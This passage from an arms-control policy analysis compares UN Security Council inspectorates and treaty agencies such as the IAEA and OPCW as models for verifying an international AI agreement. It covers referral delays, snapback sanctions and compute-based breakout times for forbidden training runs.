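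| Intrusiveness | Almost unlimited in Iraq | Limited to what members accept for themselves |
| Funding | Improvised; Iraqi assets and oil paid for much of the work in Iraq | Regular contributions from members |
| Technical staff | Borrowed or newly recruited | Permanent staff with experience of earlier inspections |
| Political independence | The Council can rewrite the mandate or let it expire | Members control the budget and can remove the agency's head |
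| If a permanent member turns against it | A veto can block renewal | The member can leave or withhold money, but cannot close the agency alone |

The greatest advantage of a verification body created by the Council is speed. UNSCOM sent its first team into Iraq about two months after Resolution 687, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after signature. But UNSCOM could borrow specialists from defence laboratories and from the delegations then negotiating the convention. An AI inspectorate would have to take many of its experts from AI companies and from the governments of the countries where they are based. If it borrowed them for a few months at a time, as UNSCOM did, an inspected state could reasonably suspect them of working for a competitor.

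The sweeping inspection powers used in Iraq are a poor precedent for AI. UNMOVIC inspectors wrote that the authority to go anywhere and inspect anything was "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections", since it came from a war that Council members had supported. They also considered unity among the permanent members a prerequisite for such inspections. Despite these powers, Iraq hid a great deal from UNSCOM, and it resisted longest when the Council was divided.

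The treaty agencies are not fully independent either, as Bustani's removal from the OPCW showed. Their main advantage is that they do not need the Council's continued approval. The Syrian investigation needed that approval every year, so Russia could end the mandate by vetoing its renewal. If a mandate is open-ended, a permanent member can instead veto the body's abolition. Drafters of a Council mandate should therefore ask for one without an expiry date. Russia and China would be hard to persuade, since they saw how difficult it was to lift the sanctions on Iraq.

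### Which foundation suits AI

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so an inspectorate that could not enter those two countries would miss most of what an AI agreement is meant to control. The Council has the legal power to send inspectors into either country, but as permanent members, both can veto the resolution, so in practice a Council body could inspect them only with their consent. A treaty is a better way to give that consent, because each member accepts the same inspections as its rivals and cannot end everyone's inspections with one vote.

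A treaty member can still withdraw. If the United States left, the agency would lose access to American data centres, and China would probably not stay for long. But withdrawal is public, and the treaty can require several months' notice during which inspections continue. Blocking the renewal of a Council mandate gives the other states no such notice period.

The delay before a treaty enters into force is a weakness when AI is advancing quickly. Signatories could apply the treaty provisionally in the meantime, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention for a month in 2013. That would probably be easier than persuading the Council to create a temporary inspectorate, and the agency could keep the same staff and records when the treaty took full effect.

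### A treaty agency with extra powers in one country

An inspection body can draw its authority from both an agreement with the state and a Council resolution. In 1991 the Council made UNSCOM responsible for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles but left the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq already had a safeguards agreement with the agency, under which inspectors mainly checked the material Iraq declared. In Resolution 687 the Council asked the agency's Director General to inspect undeclared places too, take custody of all material usable in nuclear weapons, and have the rest of the nuclear weapons programme destroyed or removed. The agency relied on UNSCOM to choose the undeclared sites.

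The agency could start quickly because it already had inspectors. Its first team reached Iraq in May 1991, a month before UNSCOM's. In 2002 and 2003 it carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, and concluded that Iraq had not revived its nuclear programme.

Ordinary safeguards also continued when the IAEA could not use its extra powers. Between 1999 and 2002, when Iraq refused to admit the Council's inspectors, IAEA staff still went once a year to check the uranium Iraq had declared. These visits could not have detected a secret plant, but they let the agency keep some access. In 2007 the Council ended the agency's special mandate together with UNMOVIC's, and the IAEA remained responsible for safeguards in Iraq.

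The best model for an AI agency is a treaty that covers the United States, China and the other members on equal terms, with the Council able to add powers in one country after a serious violation or where a government has refused to join. The treaty should specify that these powers supplement the agency's ordinary inspections and never replace them. The agency could prepare by training outside experts, as UNMOVIC did when it built a roster of more than 380 inspectors, most of whom had other jobs. It should also adopt UNMOVIC's rule that inspectors receive intelligence but give none in return, and have two independent teams analyse any disputed chip records.

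The extra powers would help only against a country that no permanent member wanted to protect. They also need a clear end point. Iraq had to prove that it had no weapons left, which UNMOVIC's inspectors later called "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". An order to delete a forbidden AI model would create a worse problem, because a copy fits on a few storage drives and inspectors could not establish that no copies remained. The Council should instead order the state to account for its large stocks of AI chips and place them under monitoring. Inspectors can check compliance by counting the chips, and the Council should lift the special measures once the count is complete.

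## Time from a detected violation to a Council decision

UNSCOM's inspectors reached Iraq quickly once the Security Council had ordered inspections, but the Council has often taken months or years to decide on a violation, and sometimes it has made no decision. Such delays would matter more under an AI agreement, because a violator with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run within days.

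In the table below, the first sign is the earliest evidence available to inspectors or the public, except in the biological case, where it is only Russia's first accusation. The decision is the Council's first vote on a resolution about the matter. Statements by the Council's president do not count, since they need every member's consent and usually impose no obligations.

| Case | First sign | Agency finding | Referral | First Council decision | First sign to referral | Referral to decision |
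|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | About September 1992 | 1 April 1993 | 1 April 1993 | 11 May 1993 | About 7 months | 40 days |
| North Korea, 2003–2006 | 22 December 2002 | 12 February 2003 | 12 February 2003 | 15 July 2006 | 52 days | 1,249 days |
| Iran, 2002–2006 | 14 August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 4 February 2006 | 31 July 2006 | 1,270 days | 177 days |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | 9 September 2026 | None by early December 2026 | About 7 years | More than 80 days so far |
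| Syria's reactor | 6 September 2007 | 9 June 2011 | 9 June 2011 | None | 1,372 days | No decision |
| Sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria | 21 August 2013 | None | None, as Syria had not joined the OPCW | 27 September 2013 | No referral | 37 days from the attack |
| Russia's biological complaint | 6 March 2022 | None | 24 October 2022 | 2 November 2022 (draft rejected) | 232 days | 9 days |

The IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council 454 days after its resolution of 12 June 2025 and 91 days after its resolution of June 2026. Sources differ on when the Board made its latest finding against Iran. The Arms Control Association dates it to June 2026, but that month's resolution, published by the IAEA (2026), recalls the finding of 12 June 2025. IntelliNews notes that the Board reaffirmed both resolutions when it reported Iran.

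The Council voted on a separate question about Iran eight days after the referral. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions on Iran for another year, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia also disputed that Iran's nuclear programme was still on the Council's agenda, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, briefed the Council on 27 October, 48 days after the Board's vote. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says observers saw the referral as largely symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes.

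### Where the time went

Most of the delay in the first Iranian case came before the Board made its finding. An Iranian opposition group revealed the nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak in August 2002. The Council adopted its first resolution 1,447 days later, and 1,137 of those days had passed by the time of the Board's finding. Findlay explains that the Board first looks for consensus and tends to ask for more inspections and reports unless the evidence is overwhelming. He calls the IAEA Statute "charmingly naive" for assuming that the agency would deal with noncompliance quickly.

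The Council then took almost six months to adopt a resolution. The five permanent members and Germany had agreed in January 2006 that the Council would wait for the Board's March meeting before acting. On 29 March the Council's president issued a statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment, and in June the six governments offered Iran a package of incentives. The Council adopted Resolution 1696 on 31 July by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar against. The resolution made the suspension compulsory and gave Iran until the end of August to comply.

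Iran continued enriching uranium. On 23 December the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1737, which banned trade in equipment for enrichment and some missile technology, and froze the assets of ten organisations and twelve people. These first sanctions came 455 days after the Board's finding. In the second Iranian case, the Board took 454 days to report its finding to the Council.

The Board deferred its report again in September 2025, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). That month Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, but by November Iran had taken no steps to carry it out. Iran formally ended the agreement after the Board passed another resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

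A second war began in February 2026. The Associated Press reports in *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access* (2026) that on 10 June the Board demanded access to the sites but again made no referral. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026), Najafi says that a memorandum of understanding followed a week later in Islamabad and that the United States violated it after three weeks. There was usually a diplomatic reason to wait, but waiting did not get inspectors into the bombed sites.

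In the second North Korean case, the Board acted quickly but the Council did not. North Korea began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras in December 2002, and expelled the inspectors a few days later. These acts needed little interpretation, and 52 days after the first seals were cut, the Board reported "further non-compliance" in a case it had first sent to the Council in 1993. The Council discussed the report in April 2003 but did not even issue a statement, largely because China preferred negotiations. Talks among six governments began in Beijing that August.

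While those talks continued, North Korea separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and in February 2005 it announced that it had nuclear weapons. The Council did not adopt Resolution 1695 until July 2006, ten days after North Korea test-fired seven missiles. The resolution condemned the launches and required states to prevent transfers that could help the missile programme. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October, 1,335 days after the Board's report. Five days later the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed wider sanctions under Chapter VII.

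The Council acted much faster in 1993, but it also asked for less. Resolution 825, adopted forty days after the Board's report, called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the NPT and honour its safeguards agreement. It imposed no sanctions, and China abstained rather than veto it.

Governments can also delay a case by withholding evidence. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007, but the United States did not give the IAEA its intelligence until April 2008. By then, Syria had demolished the remains and put up another building on the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. Syria refused most of their later requests, but the Board did not report Syria to the Council until June 2011. The Council discussed the report privately that July and took no decision.

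UN inspectors reported 26 days after the Ghouta attack, and the Council acted 11 days later. The Council moved faster when Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, condemning the invasion the same day and imposing a trade embargo four days later.

The Council's procedure does not require months of delay. A treaty deadline for making and reporting findings would have shortened both Iranian cases, and probably Syria's. It would have saved almost no time in the second North Korean case, because the permanent members were not ready to act.

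### Breakout time for an AI agreement

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from starting the forbidden activity to the result the treaty is meant to prevent. For nuclear weapons, it usually means the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. For an AI agreement that limits training, it is the time from the start of a training run above the limit to the finished model.

A training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, that it uses. Its length follows from four quantities:

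time = C / (N × P × u)

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips, P is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the share of that capacity the run uses.

The H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. At 40 per cent use, a reasonable assumption for a large run, 10,000 of these chips perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations per second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in just under three days. A thousand chips would need about 29 days.

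The limit of 10^24 FLOP comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training above that limit and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The next table gives the breakout time for both limits and two higher ones.

| Limit on training | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
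|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 292 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 292 days | 29 days |

These figures assume that the violator has already installed and connected the chips and prepared its data and code. They also assume that the run succeeds on the first attempt, without interruption. Failed runs, preliminary experiments and any further training of the finished model would add time. Spreading the work over distant sites with slow connections might halve the use of each chip, which would double every figure.

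Newer chips shorten the times. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion operations per second in a lower-precision arithmetic that developers also use for training. At 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, 10,000 B200s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve hours and 10^26 in 51 days.

If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, the Council would almost certainly be too late to stop a run on 10,000 H100s. The violator could complete three such runs in the nine days between Russia's biological complaint and the vote, and 155 in the time the Board took to report its 2025 finding. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would need 292 days to reach it. The Council might then just manage to decide before the run ended if the case moved as fast as North Korea's in 1993, which took about eight months from the first sign to the resolution. Inspectors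 would still have to notice the run almost as soon as it started.

### What frontier models need

The lower limit would already cover models that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. On 10,000 H100s, these training runs would take about 12 and 15 days, respectively.

Training the most advanced models takes more computation, though perhaps less than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. A violator with 100,000 H100s could perform that much computation in a month, but it would need methods as good as Anthropic's to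 get a comparable model.

Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. If that rate held for 454 days, the computation needed would fall about ninefold. A model that took 29 days to train when an agency's board made its finding would take just over three days on the same chips by the time the board reported it.

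Progress may have accelerated since then. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of that improvement may come from using more computation, so efficiency gains may not have doubled. But a fixed limit on computation will still permit increasingly capable models, and an agency that revises the limit once a year could fall well behind.

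### Objections to the comparison

The Council may have more time than a comparison between a three-day run and its months-long procedure suggests, because a violator must first obtain chips and somewhere to run them. Building a large data centre takes months or years, and other governments may notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists intelligence work, whistleblowers and staff interviews among the ways to find hidden computation, with satellite images as a supplement. If an agency learned of a secret site during construction, the Council might have a year or more to respond.

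This objection is a good one for a state that starts from nothing, but much weaker for one that already has large data centres, since that state could begin a forbidden run in a building inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues also focus on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a three-day run on 10,000 chips would be far shorter.

Small sites are also hard to find. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, need roughly 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. An agency that treated missing chips as a violation could report the case before any training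 began, which would gain far more time than faster Council meetings would.

A single forbidden training run would not necessarily cause a catastrophe either. Training for both of the downloadable models above exceeded the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and their release did not cause one. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. If the first violation only slightly exceeds such a limit, the Council may still have time to prevent a larger one.

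That margin of safety depends on the violator stopping near the limit. A government that has decided to break the agreement has little reason to stop at 10^24 FLOP if its chips could reach 10^26 within months. Efficiency gains also reduce the margin every year. So a low limit gives the Council more time only if the agency detects small violations and reports them promptly.

Nuclear breakout times, too, have often been shorter than the Council's procedure. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. They put it at about a year under the deal and at one or two weeks by 2024. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Grossi warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).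 The Board then waited 454 days to report its finding, and the nuclear treaties survived the delay.

Nuclear safeguards were not designed to depend on a quick Council decision. The IAEA plans its inspections around how long a state would need to turn diverted material into bomb components, which is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal. It aims to detect a diversion of such material within about a month, so that governments have warning and a state considering a violation expects to be caught. An AI agency would need to monitor large clusters of chips continuously to give comparable warning of a three-day run.

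After breakout, a slow Council decision matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state that has enriched enough uranium for a weapon would probably need months more to build a usable one, and late sanctions can still deprive it of parts for the next weapon. A finished AI model is ready to use almost at once, so late sanctions could only make it harder to run the model widely or train a successor.

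## What a referral achieves when the Council is deadlocked

Late sanctions can limit further damage, but some referrals have produced no sanctions. The Security Council took no measures in response to the IAEA Board's reports on North Korea in 2003 and Syria in 2011. By early December 2026 it had taken none in response to the latest report on Iran. Governments that wanted measures had to take them outside the Council.

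### North Korea and Syria

By the time the Council discussed the report on North Korea in April 2003, North Korea had announced that it was leaving the NPT and warned that sanctions would mean war. The Board had also told the Council that the agency could not verify whether the country had diverted nuclear material.

That May the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which countries cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons materials. Later that year the United States and its partners suspended work on two power reactors they had promised North Korea in the 1990s. Japan's parliament changed the law in February 2004 so that the government could impose trade sanctions without waiting for the Council. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North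 Korean accounts.

None of this prevented the nuclear test of October 2006. The sanctions the Council imposed afterwards did not end the programme either, so the Council's silence in 2003 may not have changed the outcome much.

After the Council's private briefing on Syria's bombed reactor in July 2011, China's ambassador said the Council should not discuss something that no longer existed. No government put a resolution on the reactor to a vote. The United States and the European Union imposed heavy sanctions on Syria that year, including a European ban on its oil, but they did so because the Syrian government was shooting protesters.

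### Iran after the September referral

When the Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, the Council was already arguing over whether its older sanctions on Iran still existed. France, Germany and the United Kingdom hold that snapback restored them in September 2025, while Russia and China deny it. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that the committee of Council members meant to supervise these sanctions was therefore not functioning. The day after the Board's vote, Russia and China opposed a push to revive the committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

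A week later they vetoed the renewal of the committee's panel of experts. Anadolu reports that the United States said it would now focus on getting a chair appointed and updating the list of sanctions targets. The British ambassador told the General Assembly that losing the panel would make the Council's work harder, but that the sanctions "remain fully in force" and bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026).

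The Council held a separate meeting on the Board's report on 27 October. Six Council members called the meeting, and Russia and China tried and failed to prevent it, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). The Council met on Iran again on 7 December to consider the Secretary-General's report on Resolution 2231, which had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Global Issues describes a briefing and a debate but no decision. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, said afterwards that the meeting had no legal basis because Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025. In Press TV's *Iran rejects politically motivated claims over nuclear program at UN Security Council* (2026), he thanks Russia and China for opposing the meeting, and Pakistan and Somalia for refusing to support it.

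The war continued. In the week of the Board's vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The two governments also held indirect talks in New York on 21 September. Three days later, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, the Arms Control Association reports. Iran therefore made inspections part of its negotiations with Washington, in which the Council had little role.

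### The case for reporting anyway

Supporters of a referral can argue that it creates an authoritative public record even if the Council does nothing. Such a record added little in 2003, because North Korea had openly expelled the inspectors and withdrawn from the NPT. It mattered more for Syria, because the main public evidence of a reactor had come from American intelligence, which few governments trusted after the search for weapons in Iraq, and the IAEA had reached its own conclusion.

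The record on Iran has been useful to both sides. Grossi told the Council in October that Iran must admit inspectors, but that the agency had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. The second statement was awkward for the American government, which had justified the war partly as a way to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. An inspector's public briefing can therefore restrain the government making an accusation as well as the one facing it.

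A referral might also give governments grounds for their own sanctions. A government can stop trading with another state without any finding, unless a treaty obliges it to trade. If a treaty does, a formal finding helps the government show that it is responding to a breach and not just protecting its own industries. But it is hard to trace any sanction to the three referrals. Japan passed its new law at least as much because of North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and governments sanctioned Syria for repression. The EU had restored its economic restrictions on Iran in 2025, a year before the Board's report.

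The agency's evidence did help governments that wanted sanctions. In June 2026 eight of them cited its figures on Iran's uranium when they urged UN members to apply the restored measures, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). This was three months before the referral, so they could make their case with the published figures alone. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, points out that the American sanctions that followed the first referral went much further than the UN's, but in that case the Council had acted first.

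The claim that a referral makes obstruction politically damaging depends on a public vote. No draft came to a vote over North Korea in 2003 or Syria's reactor in 2011, so China and Russia did not have to veto anything. The veto of September 2026 did bring some scrutiny, because since 2022 the General Assembly has required a debate within ten working days of every veto. China's delegate, Sun Lei, said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the attacks on Iran. The EU's delegate replied that no member should stop the Council from functioning, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The Assembly could also recommend measures of its own.

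The veto probably did China and Russia little harm. The attacks gave them a respectable argument, and Iran was grateful. Press TV's *Russia, China veto rejects ‘political abuse’ of UNSC* (2026) reports that the speaker of Iran's parliament hailed the veto as a rejection of "political abuse" of the Council. The vote was also about the sanctions panel, not the Board's report. Governments that want to embarrass an obstructive member over a referral have to propose a resolution on the referral itself and accept that it will fail.

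The best argument for a blocked referral is that politics can change. Syria's new government answered the agency's questions fifteen years after the Board's finding. Russia and China abstained on the finding against Iran in 2005, but voted for sanctions in December 2006. Inspectors' records also remain useful after witnesses have died and buildings are gone.

But the Syrian and North Korean cases are better evidence for the value of a finding than for the value of referring it. The Syrian case stayed open in Vienna, where the IAEA's Board had made the finding and inspectors kept asking questions. The agency could have done all that without referring the case to the Council. The Council returned to North Korea because of missile launches and a nuclear test, which it would have known about without the earlier report.

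Iran's case suggests that a referral can give Council members a new basis for meeting when they disagree about whether earlier resolutions still apply. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, asked why Western governments needed another referral if they believed the old resolutions were back in force. NIAC treats his question as part of a dispute among Iranians over what the vote meant, but there is a practical reason for another referral. Russia argues that the Council finished with Iran's nuclear programme when Resolution 2231 expired. A new report under the IAEA Statute does not depend on that resolution, so members can cite it as a reason to meet without first winning the argument about snapback. They still need nine votes to put it on the agenda.

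### What a blocked referral can cost

A referral causes delay only if governments or the agency hold back other measures until the Council acts. Japan and the United States did not wait in North Korea's case, and Article XII.C does not stop the IAEA Board from using its own penalties while the Council deliberates. The danger is that governments will treat the referral as their whole response. An AI agency could reduce this risk by sending its finding to its members and to the countries that supply AI chips on the same day it refers the case to the Council.

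The Council's silence may also embolden violators, as it probably did after the International Criminal Court's reports on Sudan's president. But a board that withholds a report because it expects a veto in effect gives the permanent members a veto over the agency as well. Withholding the report can embolden violators too, and other governments learn less about the breach.

Repeatedly returning to a blocked case can also make it harder for the Council to do unrelated work. In March 2026, Russia told the Council that it and China had blocked the adoption of that month's programme of work because of the dispute over Iran, according to a United Nations transcript.

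A more serious charge is that referral damages an agency's neutrality. Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, called the September resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's independence. Grossi has defended his staff, saying "Our reports reflect technical facts, not political judgments" in Arab News' *Iran ‘is not and was not’ developing nuclear weapons*. He is right that inspectors establish the facts and governments vote, but an accused state has little reason to respect the distinction.

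Grossi weakened his position at the same briefing by confirming that he would stand for UN Secretary-General. The Council recommends the candidate, and any permanent member can veto the choice. That gives any government he disappoints an excuse to say he was seeking another government's support, whether or not it is true. An AI treaty should bar the agency's head from seeking that post while in office.

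The agency could also defend its neutrality by reporting attacks on sites it inspects. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the Board condemned the attack within days, and the Council did so unanimously a week later. The Board's September 2026 resolution, by contrast, left out the attacks on Iran's facilities. Iran separately asked the agency's General Conference to consider prohibiting attacks on nuclear sites under safeguards. The Board would have been harder to accuse of bias if it had reported both Iran's refusals and the bombing, though the resolution's American sponsors would have been very unlikely to agree to that.

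Referral can also reduce cooperation. After the Board's vote of February 2006, Iran stopped applying the wider inspection rules it had voluntarily accepted since 2003, so the agency lost access. North Korea and Syria had little cooperation left to withdraw when the Board reported them, and the same was largely true of Iran in 2026. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). But DiCarlo told the Council in July 2026 that the agency had reported no verification on the ground under the safeguards agreement (DiCarlo, 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

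Iran said the breakdown began with the bombing. It suspended cooperation under a late June 2025 law, citing the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). After the referral, it warned that the Board was helping to bring about the "ultimate collapse" of the non-proliferation regime (Press TV, 2026). Pezeshkian's offer two weeks later was more conciliatory than this threat.

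### The finding and the attack of June 2025

Opponents of referral also fear that a government will use it to justify force. China, Russia and Iran say the Board's finding of 12 June 2025 opened the way to Israel's attack, which began early the next morning.

The order of events does not establish that. An operation of that size takes months to prepare, and Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned to attack in April. President Trump's sixty-day deadline for negotiations with Iran had also just passed. The finding may have affected the exact date or made the attack easier to justify, but the public evidence does not show whether it did either.

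The finding gave no legal permission for the attack. Under the Charter, a state may use force in self-defence or with the Council's authority, and an agency's board can provide neither justification. The Board also had not found that Iran was building a bomb. Grossi later said that Iran "is not and was not" developing nuclear weapons.

The Board had also postponed its report to the Council, so holding back the referral did not prevent the war. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 before the agency had made any finding. A better example of the danger is Iraq in 2003, when the United States and the United Kingdom argued that Iraq's breach of old Council resolutions had revived the Council's permission to use force. But they relied on resolutions the Council had adopted, and a blocked referral does not produce any.

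Most of the harm that opponents of referral fear therefore comes from the finding, or from events that neither the finding nor the referral controls. Once a board has formally accused a state, withholding the report from the Council prevents little of that harm. The exception is a state that still gives inspectors more access than it has to, as Iran did in early 2006. In that case, a short delay may be worthwhile if the inspectors are using the time to learn something.

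### When the accused has its own veto

North Korea, Syria and Iran all depended on other countries to protect them in the Council, and those countries could change their minds, as China did when it voted to sanction North Korea for testing a nuclear bomb. But the United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, would not vote for sanctions on themselves. A later government might admit a violation, as Russia did over Soviet biological weapons, but that admission took twelve years, and an AI agency could not wait that long.

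Other governments could still apply some pressure. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China since 2023 without any Council decision. The EU could bar a company's models from its market, which would hurt the company without requiring sanctions on its home country. Pressuring the United States would be harder, because many of its allies run their offices on American cloud services that they could not replace quickly.

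The agency's report would matter most to the accused state's main rival. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend its obligations if another party's material breach radically changes every party's position. The drafters of this rule had disarmament treaties in mind. If the agency found that an American company had exceeded the limit on training, China could cite the finding to suspend its own obligations and begin a training run above the limit.

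That is a strong reason to be cautious about the finding, but not much of a reason to keep it secret. China would probably have its own intelligence about a large American run, and it might overestimate the violation. An agency could establish that the run had gone only slightly over the limit and that the company had stopped. When the two governments are suspicious of each other, such details could preserve the agreement even though the Council would never vote on them.

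A threat to leave would also matter more than it does under the NPT. The NPT survived North Korea's departure, but an AI agreement would probably not last long without the United States or China. The governing board would therefore be under great pressure to avoid the word "noncompliance", much as the IAEA Board was in 2003. The staff should send their factual report to every member before the board debates whether to use that word.

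The risk of war would also be different. Governments would be reluctant to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, so sabotage or a cyberattack is more likely. A smaller country that hosts an American or Chinese developer would be more exposed to attack. The developer's home government could veto any action by the Council, and a rival that saw no lawful way to stop the training might then attack the site.

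## Penalties agreed in advance so that no new vote is needed

A permanent member can block the Council's response to a referral because the response requires a new resolution. In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, the Council promised measures over chemical weapons in Syria but left them to a later resolution, which Russia and China vetoed. In 2015 the Council tried another method on Iran, which diplomats called snapback, where old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

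### How snapback worked

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed with the Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Council endorsed the deal six days later in Resolution 2231, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council agreed to lift the sanctions in six earlier resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken certain first steps. The IAEA confirmed this in January 2016.

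Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out how the sanctions could come back. The table shows the timetable and how it ran in 2025.

| Day | Rule | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A state in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" | France, Germany and the United Kingdom did so on 28 August |
| 10 | If no member has submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, the Council's president must submit one | South Korea submitted it as president |
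| By day 30 | The Council votes on the draft | The draft failed on 19 September |
| End of day 30 | Without an adopted draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich time | They returned on 27 September |

Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary proposal to restore sanctions. Under snapback, the Council votes instead on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto by the United States, the United Kingdom or France restores them. Sievers and Daws (2015) report in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact* that some Council diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto".

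The Council had used similar rules on a smaller scale. Some of its sanctions committees adopt a decision automatically unless all their members reject it. Under Resolution 2231, certain nuclear sales to Iran went ahead unless the Council objected within five working days.

A notifying state did not need an IAEA finding, since its own belief was enough. It could also call off the process within the thirty days by telling the Council that the problem had been solved. If the sanctions returned, the Council would not punish companies for earlier business the deal had allowed.

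Snapback was fast, but it could only restore all the sanctions at once. Iran had declared that it would treat any restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal, so a government that used snapback over a small breach risked losing all of Iran's commitments. This helps explain why the Europeans waited six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 to notify the Council. By then, the mechanism was 51 days from expiring. Governments can still take years to complain, even if an automatic penalty removes the delay after a complaint.

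### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Two years later, his administration wanted to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to end in October 2020. The Security Council rejected its draft resolution on 14 August. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States, while Russia and China voted against and eleven members abstained (Davenport, 2020, *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*).

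Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo sent the Council a snapback notification. He relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States among the deal's participants. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that the United States had "ceased to be" a participant in 2018 and that its notification had no legal effect. Russia and China agreed. So did John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, although he opposed the deal. He called it "too cute by half" to claim membership only for the purposes one liked.

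The American reading had some basis, because no paragraph specified how a state stopped being a participant. But Trump himself had announced the end of American participation, and few governments would let a state keep the right to enforce an agreement it had abandoned.

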